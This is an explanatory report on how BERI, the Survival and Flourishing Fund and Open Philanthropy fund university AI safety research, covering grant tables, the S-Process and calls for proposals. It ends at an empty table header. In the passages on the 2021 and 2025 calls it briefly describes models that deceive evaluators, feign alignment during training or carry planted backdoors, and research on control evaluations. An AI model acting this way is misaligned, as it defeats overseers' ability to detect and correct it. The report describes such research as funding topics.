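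### Who has paid for BERI

EA Forum's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative* lists BERI's main funders up to July 2022 as Tallinn (over $7 million), Open Philanthropy (over $3.3 million) and SFF (over $1.6 million). The SFF money was very probably Tallinn's too, since the entries under his name in SFF's table up to then total $1,616,000. If the $7 million doesn't include it, he had given BERI more than $8.6 million.

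Some of this support was for recipients other than university groups. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative* records that BERI started two grant programmes in its first year, one of them for computing. About $2 million had gone to SFF by the time BERI stopped making grants.

Open Philanthropy first supported BERI's work with CHAI in July 2017. BERI had already helped the centre with its website and events, and might later hire research engineers, software developers or illustrators for it. Open Philanthropy had the impression that universities often struggled to spend money flexibly on this kind of help. It gave further support in January 2019.

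Later that year, Open Philanthropy recommended a third grant, of $705,000 over two years, for BERI's work with CHAI. Longterm Wiki's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative* dates it to November 2019. CHAI's $200,000 direct supplement came the same month, so 78% of that month's grant money for CHAI went through BERI. The BERI grant averaged about $350,000 a year, which helps explain how CHAI managed until its main grant was renewed in 2021.

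Other grants were meant to help BERI reach more groups. In January 2020 Open Philanthropy recommended $150,000 for BERI to establish new collaborations, and later added $100,000 for general support. It provided a further $70,000 for a larger group of collaborators in 2024.

### The university groups in SFF's table

The Survival and Flourishing Fund lists these amounts for university groups with BERI as the payee:

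| Group | University | Amounts by year | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) | UC Berkeley | 2021: $498,000; 2022: $168,000; 2023: $631,000 | $1,297,000 |
| Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity (CLTC) | UC Berkeley | 2023: $522,000; 2025: $141,000; 2026: $57,000 | $720,000 |
| Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) | Oxford | 2021: $495,000 | $495,000 |
| Stanford Existential Risks Initiative (SERI) | Stanford | 2021: $347,000 | $347,000 |
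| Existential Risk Laboratory (XLab) | Chicago | 2026: $329,000 | $329,000 |
| Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), then part of FHI | Oxford | 2021: $270,000 | $270,000 |
| ALL | Not stated | 2022: $150,000 | $150,000 |
| DMIP | Not stated | 2024: $66,000 | $66,000 |
| Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) | Cambridge | 2020: $20,000; 2021: $37,000 | $57,000 |
| SRL | Not stated | 2023: $52,000 | $52,000 |

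SFF doesn't say what ALL, DMIP or SRL stand for. They are probably university laboratories, because SFF labels them as BERI collaborations, as it does most of the university groups. The total is $3,783,000 with them and $3,515,000 without them.

The two Berkeley centres account for 53% of the larger total. Tallinn provided 84% of that total, and most of the rest came from Jed McCaleb's $250,000 for CHAI in 2021 and Moskovitz's $310,000 for XLab in 2026.

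A group can receive money through its university and BERI at the same time. In the first half of 2021, the Cambridge centre received $145,000 from Tallinn through Cambridge in America, which collects gifts for the university, as well as the $37,000 through BERI. This division seems sensible if the university can handle the centre's regular spending and BERI is needed only for occasional purchases.

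The table leaves out the Oxford China Policy Lab, which is harder to classify because SFF doesn't describe it as part of the University of Oxford. Not counting matching pledges, SFF has listed $2,357,000 for the lab through BERI since 2022, which is more than it has listed for any group in the table. Including the lab would raise the larger total by 62%.

### What the groups think of the service

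In January 2022, BERI ran an anonymous survey of 58 people from its 14 university collaborations, and 28 replied. On average, they thought 35% of the projects BERI had helped would not have happened without its help, and another 54% would have gone ahead, but more slowly or with more work on their part.

Many of the comments praised BERI's speed. One person said it helped with processes that were otherwise "incredibly painful or impossible", and another doubted they could have set up their organisation without it. Few respondents complained. One thought BERI's advice was good only about 90% of the time, and another had lost its help after changing organisations.

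These answers are encouraging but probably too favourable. Half of the people BERI contacted didn't reply, and those who did were judging a free service they might want to keep. The averages also give every respondent equal weight, so a person with one small project counts as much as someone with ten. Only 23 people answered a question about harm, and 22 of them said BERI had made none of their projects slower or more difficult.

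### Drawbacks

University rules slow down hiring and purchasing partly so that someone can check prices, look for conflicts of interest and make sure jobs are filled fairly. When BERI hires or buys for a group, the university may not make those checks.

FHI may be an example. SFF recommended the $495,000 for BERI's work with the institute in 2021, when the philosophy faculty had frozen FHI's hiring and fundraising. SFF doesn't explain what the money was for, but an outside charity was one of the few ways left for FHI to get more help. FHI's researchers would naturally have welcomed the help, but the faculty could reasonably have seen it as a way around the freeze.

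When SFF recommends money to BERI for CHAI, Critch has a connection to all three organizations. He set up SFF with Tallinn's support, is BERI's volunteer president, and has a part-time post at CHAI. SFF uses independent assessors who change regularly, and there is no sign that anyone acted improperly.

BERI's *Transparency* page links to a conflict-of-interest policy and a code of conduct that covers employees and contractors. People can also complain anonymously to a mediator who doesn't work for BERI. These protections are useful, but BERI chose them, and a university might want stricter ones.

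The staff BERI hires may also have less secure jobs than members of the group they work with. Open Philanthropy's $705,000 grant supported CHAI for two years but the machine learning researchers at BERI for only one. The code of conduct gives such staff some protection at work, but it doesn't entitle them to a university post when the funding ends.

The money is also harder to trace, although some universities keep a record. Teesside University, for example, has an entry called *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative collaboration fund* for a project on existential risks from AI that ran from January to December 2021, but the entry lists no amount.

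Grantable's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative*, a summary of American tax filings, lists $19.6 million in grants to BERI from 2020 to 2024. SFF's table lists about $4.6 million over the same years, less than a quarter of that total. The largest source in the filings is the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, with $12.9 million, but its name doesn't show which donors decided to give.

BERI publishes its tax filings and annual reports, along with financial statements for most years, and nearly all of those statements are audited. It lists donors who have agreed to be named, including some who gave through donor-advised funds, and groups the others together by year. Outsiders can check how much BERI received and spent, but often can't connect a donor with a particular university group.

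### BERI in 2026

BERI's range has widened a good deal. BERI's *Mission* (2021) lists CHAI, the Cambridge centre and FHI as examples of its academic partners. A NetAtlas copy of its website from December 2025 also links to Krueger's laboratory and to Sculpting Evolution, a biology group at MIT. Most of BERI's collaborations in 2022 were on AI research, according to sawyer, but a total for BERI would include some work on other risks.

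BERI's homepage now claims support for more than 150 groups and projects, although it also gives the number as over 115 and over 105. BERI also reports more than $33 million in programme spending since 2017. BERI (2022) reported over $4 million of support for university groups, and a call issued after its 2022 annual report gave a figure of over $6 million. The $33 million covers a wider range of spending, so comparing it with the earlier figures doesn't show how much support for universities has grown.

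An earlier version of the homepage described university groups as BERI's "primary focus". The current one puts fiscally sponsored projects beside them. SFF's recommendations to BERI have changed in the same direction, as these sums without matching pledges show:

| Year | University groups | Other projects | BERI's general work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $20,000 | None | $247,000 |
| 2021 | $1,647,000 | None | None |
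| 2022 | $318,000 | $10,000 | None |
| 2023 | $1,205,000 | $695,000 | $60,000 |
| 2024 | $66,000 | $219,000 | $126,000 |
| 2025 | $141,000 | $849,000 | None |
| 2026 | $386,000 | $2,080,000 | $549,000 |

In 2021 all of the money was for university groups. By 2026 their share had fallen to about an eighth, and the Berkeley cybersecurity centre and XLab were the only university groups to receive any. The Oxford China Policy Lab received $1,395,000 that year, and counting it as an Oxford group would raise the university share to 59%.

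## Jaan Tallinn and the Survival and Flourishing Fund

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) began in 2019 by spending roughly $2 million of Tallinn's money that it had received through BERI. Every grant it lists for 2019 came from its own donor-advised fund, and the only university recipient was the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge.

Donors' names first appear in the table in 2020, which is also the last year that SFF's own account appears. By the end of that year the account had paid for $2.88 million in grants, so it must have received more than BERI's gift or earned something on it. The list for 2019 may also be incomplete, because SFF reports distributing $2.01 million in the last quarter of that year and the table has only $920,000.

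SFF now mainly advises donors, and its rounds have grown from $1.8 million in the first half of 2020 to $63.6 million in 2026. Most of the money goes to independent non-profits. AI safety also receives a larger share than it used to, according to an outside analysis, *SFF 2025 funding by cause area*. It classed 86% of the 2025 money as AI and 7% as biological risks, and its author had the impression that earlier rounds were more varied.

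### How the S-Process divides the money

*SFF’s “S-process” for making grant recommendations*, from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, credits the method to Critch, Tallinn and Oliver Habryka. Habryka has also helped run the Long-Term Future Fund. The S stands for “simulation” because evaluators can see how their opinions would affect the grants before anyone commits to them.

SFF and its donors choose the evaluators for each round, usually six. Each evaluator draws a curve for each applicant showing how much good another dollar would do at different levels of funding. The curve normally falls as funding rises. A lab's first $100,000 might pay for a student it badly needs, and its fifth $100,000 for equipment it could do without.

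The donor draws similar curves for the evaluators, showing the value of letting each one allocate another dollar. A donor who trusts one evaluator more can therefore give that person more money to allocate.

The software then lets the evaluators take turns. On each turn, an evaluator's money goes to the applicant that ranks highest on that evaluator's curves. The evaluators review the results, vote on which applications to discuss, and redraw their curves if they change their minds. They can repeat this until the last meeting ends. The donor may then adjust the amounts or make grants that the process didn't support.

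Tallinn publishes his priorities, though evaluators can depart from them. According to *AI safety funder bulletin*, he wants restrictions on AI, such as liability laws, speed limits and off-switches, and favours some uses of AI, including healthcare technology. Much of the work on restrictions suits lawyers and campaigners better than university laboratories.

### An example with two evaluators

Suppose a donor has $500,000 for a robotics lab, a law group and a philosophy group. Two evaluators, Anna and Ben, score the value of each successive $100,000:

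| Applicant | Anna: first, second, third | Ben: first, second, third |
|---|---|---|
| Robotics lab | 10, 8, 3 | 5, 2, 1 |
| Law group | 6, 4, 1 | 4, 3, 1 |
| Philosophy group | 0, 0, 0 | 8, 5, 2 |

The donor scores Anna 10, 8, 6 and 3 for allocating a first, second, third and fourth $100,000. Ben's scores are 9, 7 and 4. The five highest scores are 10, 9, 8, 7 and 6, so Anna allocates $300,000 and Ben allocates $200,000.

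Anna goes first and chooses the robotics lab, which she scores at 10. Ben chooses the philosophy group, which he scores at 8. Anna then gives the robotics lab another $100,000, which she scores at 8, still her highest score. Ben chooses the philosophy group again because he scores more funding for it at 5 and the law group at 4. Anna scores a third $100,000 for the robotics lab at only 3, so she gives her last $100,000 to the law group, which she scores at 6.

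The robotics lab and the philosophy group get $200,000 each, and the law group gets $100,000. If the donor averaged the two evaluators' scores instead, the law group would get $200,000 and the philosophy group $100,000. Taking turns helps the philosophy group because Ben can fund it even though Anna thinks it is worthless.

SFF deliberately favors projects that excite one evaluator over projects that everyone finds acceptable, so a professor needs one strong supporter among the evaluators. Evaluators can also publicly object to a recommendation. In 2024 and 2025 they did so for three recipients, none of them a university.

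SFF has also added a simulated evaluator that uses the average of everyone's curves, which gives applicants with broad but mild support some chance of funding too. It recommended $3.58 million of the $34.33 million in 2025.

### Speculation grants and matching pledges

An SFF grant round takes six to eight months, which is a long time for a lab that has to make an offer to a student. SFF therefore also offers speculation grants, which usually arrive within a month of approval. Speculators, chosen by Tallinn or an SFF adviser, approve these grants.

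The recipient keeps the speculation grant even if the evaluators later recommend less, and gets the difference if they recommend more. A speculation grant also guarantees that an application is eligible for the main evaluation, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund says that over 95% of the applications evaluated in past rounds had one. Evaluators can add an application without one, but rarely do. Speculators, some of whom are anonymous, therefore have a good deal of influence over who gets considered.

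SFF introduced matching pledges in 2025 so that recipients would depend less on its own donors. Applicants choose a rate between 25 cents and $4 from Tallinn for each outside dollar. Accepting a pledge also boosts them in the S-Process, because the software counts the value of the outside money. Only two direct university grants have included pledges, the one for Toronto and Michigan in 2025 and one for Stanford in 2026.

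Universities can submit several applications to a round if each comes from a separate lab with its own plan. By default, recipients in 2026 must publish their work openly and release any software under permissive licences. The requirement probably suits most academic safety researchers, but it could be awkward for a university that wants to license their inventions.

### Direct grants up to 2023

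These are the payments to universities and their foundations that SFF lists up to 2023, leaving out one mental health degree and a biology grant:

| Round | Recipient | University | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019, third quarter | CSER | Cambridge | $40,000 |
| 2019, fourth quarter | CSER | Cambridge | $50,000 |
| 2020, second half | CHAI | UC Berkeley | $779,000 |
| 2020, second half | FHI's Research Scholars Programme | Oxford | $248,000 |
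| 2020, second half | Stanford Existential Risks Initiative | Stanford | $125,000 |
| 2021, first half | David Krueger's group | Cambridge | $1,000,000 |
| 2021, first half | Andrew Critch at CHAI | UC Berkeley | $898,000 |
| 2021, first half | CSER | Cambridge | $145,000 |
| 2021, first half | Laboratory for Social Minds | Carnegie Mellon | $11,000 |
| 2022, first half | Social Science Prediction Platform | Toronto | $346,000 |
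| 2022, first half | Laboratory for Social Minds | Carnegie Mellon | $244,000 |
| 2022, second half | Not named | Wisconsin-Madison | $309,000 |
| 2023, first half | Existential Risk Laboratory | Chicago | $380,000 |
| 2023, first half | Roman Yampolskiy's Cybersecurity Lab | Louisville | $274,000 |
| 2023, second half | Max Tegmark's group | MIT | $223,000 |
| 2023, second half | Australian Responsible Autonomous Agents Group | Federation University | $83,000 |

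CHAI's $779,000 grant was the largest in its round and came about a year before Open Philanthropy's grant to launch the centre was due to end. Since then, SFF has listed no direct payment to the centre as a whole, although BERI has received money for the centre.

None of the three grants from 2022 clearly funded AI safety research. Two went to social science groups, and the entry for Wisconsin-Madison lists no person or subject. Yampolskiy's 2023 grant is much easier to classify as AI safety, because he is known for arguing that people may never be able to control very advanced AI.

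The figure for MIT is too low. Tallinn had given Tegmark's group $1 million on his own initiative before the evaluators finished their work. Their $223,000 recommendation was smaller, so SFF treated it as part of his gift. Tegmark and Tallinn co-founded FLI, so they presumably already knew each other.

Counting MIT at $1 million, the direct grants up to 2023 total $5.93 million. Krueger, Tegmark and Critch account for almost half of that.

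### Critch's grant and the rules on conflicts of interest

Critch worked full-time at CHAI before he started a healthcare company. His $898,000 was about 9% of the money in its funding round, and more than SFF had recommended for CHAI six months earlier. Critch had helped to set up SFF and design the process through which he received the money.

SFF has rules for evaluators with a conflict of interest in an application. In one past round, evaluators voted on every declared conflict, and voted again if a new one came up. An evaluator with a conflict could answer questions about the applicant, but couldn't take any other part in the discussion or direct money to the applicant.

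These rules would have kept Critch from funding himself if he had been an evaluator, and nothing suggests that he funded himself. They don't clearly cover someone who built the process but isn't evaluating that round. SFF also lets evaluators and donors talk privately outside the process as much as they like.

One enthusiastic evaluator can secure a grant, so an applicant loses fairly little when another has to step aside. The recusal rule is therefore fair to a good lab that has a friend among the evaluators, but it doesn't prevent two evaluators from each supporting the other's group.

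Outsiders can't reliably check for connections between evaluators and grant recipients. Six of the twelve evaluators in 2024 and three of the twelve in 2025 kept their names private. Some entries for university projects also don't name the project leader, so even a complete list of evaluators would leave some connections hidden.

### Mila and other gifts outside the S-Process

SFF's Initiative Committee, which doesn't require applications, made 28 grants totaling $16.6 million in 2024, its first year, compared with $19.9 million in the S-Process's main round.

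Mila's $4 million grant was one of these and is the largest entry in SFF's table. SFF describes it as general support for the Safe AI for Humanity programme. It was about two-thirds larger than Open Philanthropy's 2017 grant of $2.4 million to the same institute, but SFF doesn't say how many years its grant was meant to cover, so the annual amounts can't be compared.

Mila didn't have to write an application or wait for a round to finish, which is sensible for a well-known institute that Tallinn already knows he wants to fund. But nobody had to compare the programme with what a dozen smaller labs could have done with the same money. The public also learns less about the committee's reasons, because SFF doesn't publish a breakdown of support as it does for the S-Process.

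The committee's other university grant was the $400,000 for Brynjolfsson's work at Stanford.

A speculation grant had a similar effect at the Australian National University. The table lists $480,000 for its Machine Intelligence and Normative Theory lab, but the evaluators had recommended only $32,000, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024). The lab kept the full $480,000 because speculators had already awarded it. The $448,000 difference was more than half of the total by which speculation grants exceeded the evaluators' recommendations in that round.

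Tallinn gave universities and Mila about $7.8 million in 2023 and 2024, not counting the hardware round, in which other donors paid for the university awards. Evaluators had recommended at most $2.2 million of that. Excluding Mila, they had recommended a little over half of the remaining money. In those two years, a university's largest gifts were more likely to come from Tallinn, his committee or a speculator than through the S-Process, SFF's best-known feature.

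### Did the fairness track bring in new labs?

SFF divided its evaluators into three tracks in 2024. The main track has six evaluators and the largest budget. The three evaluators on the freedom track look for ways to prevent AI from concentrating power in governments or companies. The three on the fairness track consider how AI could help people who have little power. Applicants can request attention from either smaller track, but evaluators in all three can support any eligible application.

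The announcements show where each university's recommendation came from, in thousands of dollars:

| Recipient | Year | Main | Freedom | Fairness | Simulated average | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emma Pierson, UC Berkeley | 2024 | 0 | 0 | 365 | 0 | 365 |
| AI Governance Lab, Brown | 2024 | 0 | 0 | 326 | 0 | 326 |
| AI: Futures and Responsibility Programme, Cambridge | 2024 | 0 | 0 | 233 | 47 | 280 |
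| Machine Learning for Socio-technical Systems Lab, Rhode Island | 2024 | 0 | 0 | 163 | 0 | 163 |
| Vanderbilt University | 2024 | 0 | 0 | 38 | 0 | 38 |
| Machine Intelligence and Normative Theory lab, Australian National University | 2024 | 4 | 0 | 8 | 20 | 32 |
| History Lab, Columbia | 2024 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 27 | 27 |
| Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative | 2025 | 0 | 12 | 154 | 144 | 311 |
| Angelina Wang's Responsible AI Lab, Cornell | 2025 | 0 | 0 | 170 | 0 | 170 |
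| Language research group, Toronto and Michigan | 2025 | 48 | 36 | 17 | 0 | 101 |

In 2024, 92% of the money that the evaluators recommended for universities came from the fairness track. That was about half of the track's $2.26 million. The evaluators recommended $4,000 of the main track's $11.78 million for a university.

Pierson, Brown, Rhode Island and Vanderbilt had no earlier entries in SFF's table, and no other track supported them. This is good evidence that the fairness evaluators found labs the rest of SFF would have missed. These researchers may still have had ties to people who work on existential risk but not applied before.

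The track gave newcomers less support in 2025, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Wang's lab at Cornell was the only new university group that depended entirely on it. The track also provided all of the $141,000 for Berkeley's cybersecurity centre, paid through BERI, but SFF had supported that centre since 2023. The track's largest recommendation was $318,000 for GovAI, and it recommended $170,000 for FAR AI, an AI safety non-profit that had received SFF money for years. Those two organisations accounted for 27% of the track's recommendations.

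The fairness track is also small. It recommended $1.8 million in 2025, slightly below SFF's lowest estimate. The freedom track recommended $13.99 million, more than three times SFF's highest estimate for that track, but only about $48,000 of that was for universities.

Most of the recipients that first appeared in 2024 haven't appeared again either. Pierson, Brown and Rhode Island have no later entries under those names, and Vanderbilt's 2026 entry is for only $5,000. One grant can help a lab hire someone or finish a project, but it probably won't make AI safety a lasting part of the lab's work.

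### Moskovitz joins in 2026

When SFF invited applications for 2026, it named Tallinn as the only donor and expected the main round to distribute between $14 million and $28 million. The total came to $63.64 million, partly because Dustin Moskovitz had joined.

Moskovitz's name is on 70 entries totaling $29.0 million. Tallinn's entries total $25.1 million in unconditional grants and $9.0 million in matching pledges, so the round could have exceeded SFF's estimate even without Moskovitz. SFF lists Moskovitz personally rather than Good Ventures or Coefficient Giving. Neither he nor SFF seems to have published his reasons. He and Tallinn are also among the first donors to a separate fund that Habryka announced the same year, according to *AI safety funder bulletin*.

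The two men didn't usually split grants evenly. Lightcone Infrastructure, a non-profit, received $3.0 million from Moskovitz and $178,000 from Tallinn, not counting matching money, while Tallinn alone supported GovAI. Tallinn paid for nearly all of the direct university grants too:

| Recipient | University | Tallinn | Moskovitz |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIL Lab | Cornell | $433,000 | $27,000 |
| HealthcareAI | UC Berkeley | $297,000 | None |
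| Civic Machines Lab | Technical University of Munich | $170,000 | None |
| Lean Verification for Safe AI | Stanford | $35,000, plus up to $40,000 in matching money | None |
| Conference on applied category theory | Tallinn University of Technology | $4,000 | $26,000 |
| AI & Public Feedback Workshop | UC Berkeley | $15,000 | None |
| Formal Epistemology and AI Safety | Vanderbilt | $5,000 | None |

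Moskovitz provided $53,000 of the $1.01 million in unconditional grants, or about 5%. Almost half of that was for a mathematics conference at a university in Tallinn, Estonia.

He gave far more to groups that receive their money through BERI, including $310,000 for the Existential Risk Laboratory at Chicago and $1,246,000 for the Oxford China Policy Lab. His small direct contribution therefore doesn't mean that he objects to university research. He may have seen less need to fund it through SFF because Coefficient Giving already funds a lot of it with his money.

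The names of the seven university grants are the main clue to what they fund. The Stanford project presumably uses Lean, software for writing mathematical proofs that a computer can check, to show that an AI system or AI-written code does what it should. Vanderbilt's group studies formal epistemology, which uses mathematics to analyse what people have good reason to believe.

Munich's lab appears to study AI in public life, and the Berkeley workshop dealt with public feedback on AI. Either could count as governance research. The LIL Lab received $460,000, the largest direct university grant of the round, but its entry lists no subject.

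HealthcareAI fits Tallinn's interest in useful medical technology, but it probably isn't AI safety in the usual sense. Counting only projects with "safety" in their names would surely be too strict, since the LIL Lab may well do safety research. Doing so would reduce the year's unconditional total from $1.01 million to $40,000.

SFF also expects to announce its recommendations for three smaller rounds, on climate change, animal welfare and human self-enhancement, by the end of November. Tallinn is the only donor it has named for these rounds, and universities could still receive some of the money.

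## Calls for proposals from Open Philanthropy and Coefficient Giving

A call for proposals is a funder's public invitation to apply for money on topics it has chosen. Open Philanthropy had instead approached professors for its first wave of faculty grants and let them propose the topics. A call is open to researchers the funder doesn't know, as FLI's competitions were, but their projects have to fit its topics.

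Applicants also have to plan those projects without pay. Unlike FLI's grant winners, successful applicants don't always share a fixed sum. In 2025, Open Philanthropy was prepared to spend well over its planned budget if it received enough good proposals.

### The 2021 call on deep learning

In October 2021 Open Philanthropy invited proposals for alignment research that used deep learning, the training of large neural networks on data. Beckstead and Bergal, two of its staff, explained why it might not be enough to train a system by rewarding output that people approve of. People may be unable to judge very complicated work, and a capable system might learn to produce work that only looks good.

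Even with reliable judgements, a system could behave well throughout training and then competently pursue the wrong goal in a new situation. In the most worrying case, it would already have that goal during training and behave well only until its developers released it.

Proposals had to fit one of four research directions. Good Ventures lists these recipients, one of them under "other":

| Direction | Aim | Recipients |
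|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | Finding out how a neural network works inside | David Bau (Northeastern), Yonatan Belinkov (Technion), Eugene Belilovsky (Concordia), Ruth Fong (Princeton), Surya Ganguli (Stanford), Roger Grosse (Toronto) |
| Measuring and forecasting risks | Measuring failures and predicting how they will change as systems improve | David McAllester (Toyota Technological Institute at Chicago), Michael Wellman (Michigan) |
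| Human feedback | Training systems on work that people find too hard or slow to judge | Yoav Artzi (Cornell), Samuel Bowman (New York University), Greg Durrett (Texas), Faramarz Fekri (Georgia Tech), Mohit Iyyer (Massachusetts), Daniel Kang (Illinois), Victor Veitch (Chicago) |
| Truthful and honest AI | Getting models to avoid falsehoods and report what they believe | David Blei (Columbia), Peter Clark (Allen Institute for AI), Dylan Hadfield-Menell (MIT), Tatsunori Hashimoto (Stanford), He He (New York University), Dan Klein (UC Berkeley), David Krueger (Cambridge), Colin Raffel (North Carolina) |
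| Other | Not stated | Chelsea Finn (Stanford) |

A project could normally cost up to $1 million and last up to two years. Academics, company employees and independent researchers could apply with a description of two to five pages. The description had to explain how the results would help prevent the failures that worried the funder. Beckstead and Bergal promised to examine that explanation critically, which gave them some protection against funding ordinary research presented as safety work.

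Open Philanthropy planned to tell applicants by late February 2022 whether they had passed the first stage, interview some of them, and decide by late March. Its *Request for proposals for projects in AI alignment* says that applicants got an extra week after the January deadline. Winners had to send a three-page progress report every six months, a more formal arrangement than the regular conversations Open Philanthropy had planned with Liang.

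Open Philanthropy dates the awards to April 2022. It gives only a total, with no individual amounts, and doesn't seem to have published the number of applicants. In 2022 it put the total at $14,459,002. By March 2024 it had raised the total to $15,700,072 and added Ganguli, Kang and Krueger to the list. The May 2025 total is $16,604,737, and Belinkov is the only new name. If no other award changed, his was $904,665, close to the usual limit.

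The 2022 list also included four people with no institution, who were no longer listed by 2024. Open Philanthropy had stopped naming most individuals by then, so the total probably still includes their money. This makes the average university award hard to calculate, but the first and latest lists both have 24 names, which suggests $600,000 to $700,000 each. Over two years, that would be about as much per year as Liang received from his 2017 grant.

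Jacob Steinhardt and Owain Evans helped write the call but aren't among its named winners. *Open Philanthropy 2021 AI Alignment RFP* (abergal, 2021) credits Steinhardt as a co-author of the direction on measuring risks. Evans, who had won money in both of FLI's competitions, co-wrote the direction on truthful AI. Having researchers help draft the topics probably improved the questions, though only two professors won money in Steinhardt's direction.

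Beckstead and Bergal ruled out renewals but said they might invite people who did outstanding work to apply for more funding. Bau got a second grant, $562,128 over two years, for research on interpreting large language models. The entry for that grant was already online in 2022, so the funder can't have seen much of his work under the first.

### Tests for AI agents

In 2023 Open Philanthropy opened two calls for proposals on what language models could do. The larger one sought benchmarks (standard sets of tasks for comparing AI systems) for agents, which are language models that carry out tasks by taking actions such as running code or using a website. Open Philanthropy thought almost no existing benchmarks were designed to measure how well agents would handle the difficult, open-ended tasks in most professions.

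The companion call covered other research on the effects of language models, including forecasts. Academics, non-profits and independent researchers could apply to either call, and Coefficient Giving notes that companies could too, if they spent the money only on the project. Staff evaluated proposals as they arrived, so good early ones didn't have to wait for a deadline. Comparing all the applicants with each other, as FLI's panels had done, was therefore harder.

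Coefficient Giving closed the companion call in May 2024 after making $2 million in grants, including one for a panel of experts to forecast AI's abilities and economic effects. Benchmarks that measure what agents can do received far more. The technical safety team spent roughly $25 million on them in 2024, according to *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025* (Berger, 2025). That was more than half of the $46 million the team spent that year.

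At least three large university grants fit the benchmark call: Liang's at Stanford, Arvind Narayanan's at Princeton, and Karthik Narasimhan's, also at Princeton, which provides $1,045,620 to test agents on software engineering tasks. The three total $4.85 million, about a fifth of the $25 million if all of them were made under the call.

A good benchmark can also help companies build more capable agents, because it gives them a score to improve. *Thoughts on these $1M and $500k AI safety grants*, a post on an effective altruism forum, objected that at least two of the grants went to professors who were developing agents, and quoted Narasimhan's stated goal of building "intelligent agents". *Open Phil releases RFPs on LLM Benchmarks and Forecasting*, a summary of the two calls, mentions a post by Ajeya Cotra, a member of the funder's staff, on whether the calls would speed up AI development.

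Narasimhan's stated goal is fairly weak evidence against his grant. The money was for a test, and people who build agents are likely to know which tests are realistic. The worry would be stronger if developers used the benchmark mainly to train and advertise better agents. But governments would struggle to set rules for dangerous abilities without a way to measure them. Berger reports that the American and British governments, OpenAI and Anthropic were already using some of the benchmarks the team had funded, to help measure whether AI could assist with cyberattacks or the creation of pandemics.

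In 2025, Open Philanthropy's follow-up *Request for Proposals* on improving capability evaluations required new benchmarks to be relevant to global catastrophic risks, so a test of ordinary office work would no longer have qualified.

### Letting others choose the professors

Open Philanthropy also funded organisations that chose grant recipients themselves. It recommended $5 million to the National Science Foundation (NSF), which would pass the money on to research projects through its Safe Learning-Enabled Systems programme.

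According to NSF's *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems*, the programme funded work on systems that could withstand extreme events and on ways of monitoring them for unsafe behaviour. NSF announced $10.9 million in awards, and ExecutiveGov, a news site about the American government, counted 11 projects, an average of almost $1 million each. Some concerned reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards. One approach was to have the system predict the full range of an action's possible outcomes, including rare bad ones, instead of only the average.

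A joint programme with a government agency can reach researchers who don't follow AI safety funders. It may also make the subject more respectable, as Open Philanthropy had hoped its first grants would. But the NSF programme used "safety" in a broad sense, closer to its meaning in ordinary engineering, and Open Philanthropy had less control over the projects than in its own calls.

The $5 million grant is excluded from both the direct and the university-linked counts because it went to a government agency, though much of this philanthropic money probably ended up at universities. The other $5.9 million or more in the first round of awards didn't come from Open Philanthropy.

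Open Philanthropy also gave $12 million to the non-profit FAR AI to distribute. FAR AI's *Grantmaking* describes a programme for academics and independent researchers. FAR AI considers only people nominated by experts with a strong record, because it has too few staff to evaluate everyone. One grant went to Nicholas Tomlin at UC Berkeley to study how to explain the decisions of AI systems that play chess and Go better than any person.

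The $12 million exceeds the total of all project grants in Open Philanthropy's first wave. A researcher still needs to know a nominator to get any of it, though the nominators may know many more researchers than the funder's own staff do.

### The 2025 technical safety call

In early 2025 Open Philanthropy opened a much larger call. Open Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals* (2025) set out plans to spend roughly $40 million in five months, more than twice the total for the 2021 call. It covered 21 areas of research:

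| Group | Areas | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial machine learning | 5 | Finding inputs that make an agent do what its developers tried to prevent |
| Sophisticated misbehaviour | 5 | Finding out when a model pretends to be aligned during training |
| Transparency | 7 | Using signals inside a model to catch harmful actions |
| Trust from first principles | 2 | Estimating the chance of a failure too rare to find by ordinary testing |
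| Other approaches | 2 | New ways to align systems far more capable than people |

Open Philanthropy was especially interested in eight of the areas. One was control evaluations, in which researchers assume that AI systems may be working against them and test whether the safeguards would still hold. Another was backdoors, which are hidden bad behaviours that researchers plant in a model to see whether normal safety training can find or remove them. Both kinds of experiment can produce a clear result within a year or two.

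Open Philanthropy set a high bar for proposals in three areas, including conceptual work on the risks of AI and entirely new approaches to aligning superintelligent systems. It chose areas partly because its own evaluators knew them, and warned that the list was not an objective ranking. Favoring familiar areas was reasonable for a call that had to handle many proposals quickly. But Open Philanthropy also thought that many existing safety techniques would fail once AI could outsmart people, so the high bar may have made some of the work it most needed the hardest to get funded.

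Applicants began with a 300-word expression of interest, and Open Philanthropy aimed to reply within two weeks. If it invited a full proposal, it recommended sending it within six weeks and hoped to decide about two months later. A professor who kept to this schedule could have an answer in about four months, compared with six to eight for a round of SFF's S-Process. The deadline for expressions of interest was 15 April, though late applicants could still try until July.

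Grants would typically be between $50,000 and $5 million. A graduate student could ask for computing, and a professor could ask for salaries and expenses for a project of six months to two years. Start-up packages for new academic labs were open even to people still looking for a university job. Such a package would have helped Krueger in 2021, when he had to combine money from three donors to fund his Cambridge group.

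Open Philanthropy limited overhead to 10% of a project's direct costs, a stricter limit than FLI's 15%. If a university didn't charge overhead on gifts, Open Philanthropy might be able to pay through the university's gift office instead. That would help the researchers, but it would also make the grant look like an ordinary donation in the university's accounts.

The call was partly an experiment to gauge demand for safety funding. Coefficient Giving doesn't seem to have published the result or a list of recipients. The best evidence is its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), which reports that technical safety giving rose from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025, across more than 200 grants. The letter credits the increase partly to the call, and adds that the team changed its approval process to move faster.

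The $111 million increase is nearly three times the call's planned budget of $40 million. Open Philanthropy may have exceeded that budget, which it was free to do, or much of the increase may have come from grants outside the call. The number of grants and the total do not show how much universities received, because non-profits and individuals could apply on the same terms.

### University grants with published amounts

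These are the grants with a known amount that Open Philanthropy has recommended to universities for AI work since its 2021 call, apart from the awards made under that call:

| University | Recipient | Amount | Topic |
|---|---|---|---|
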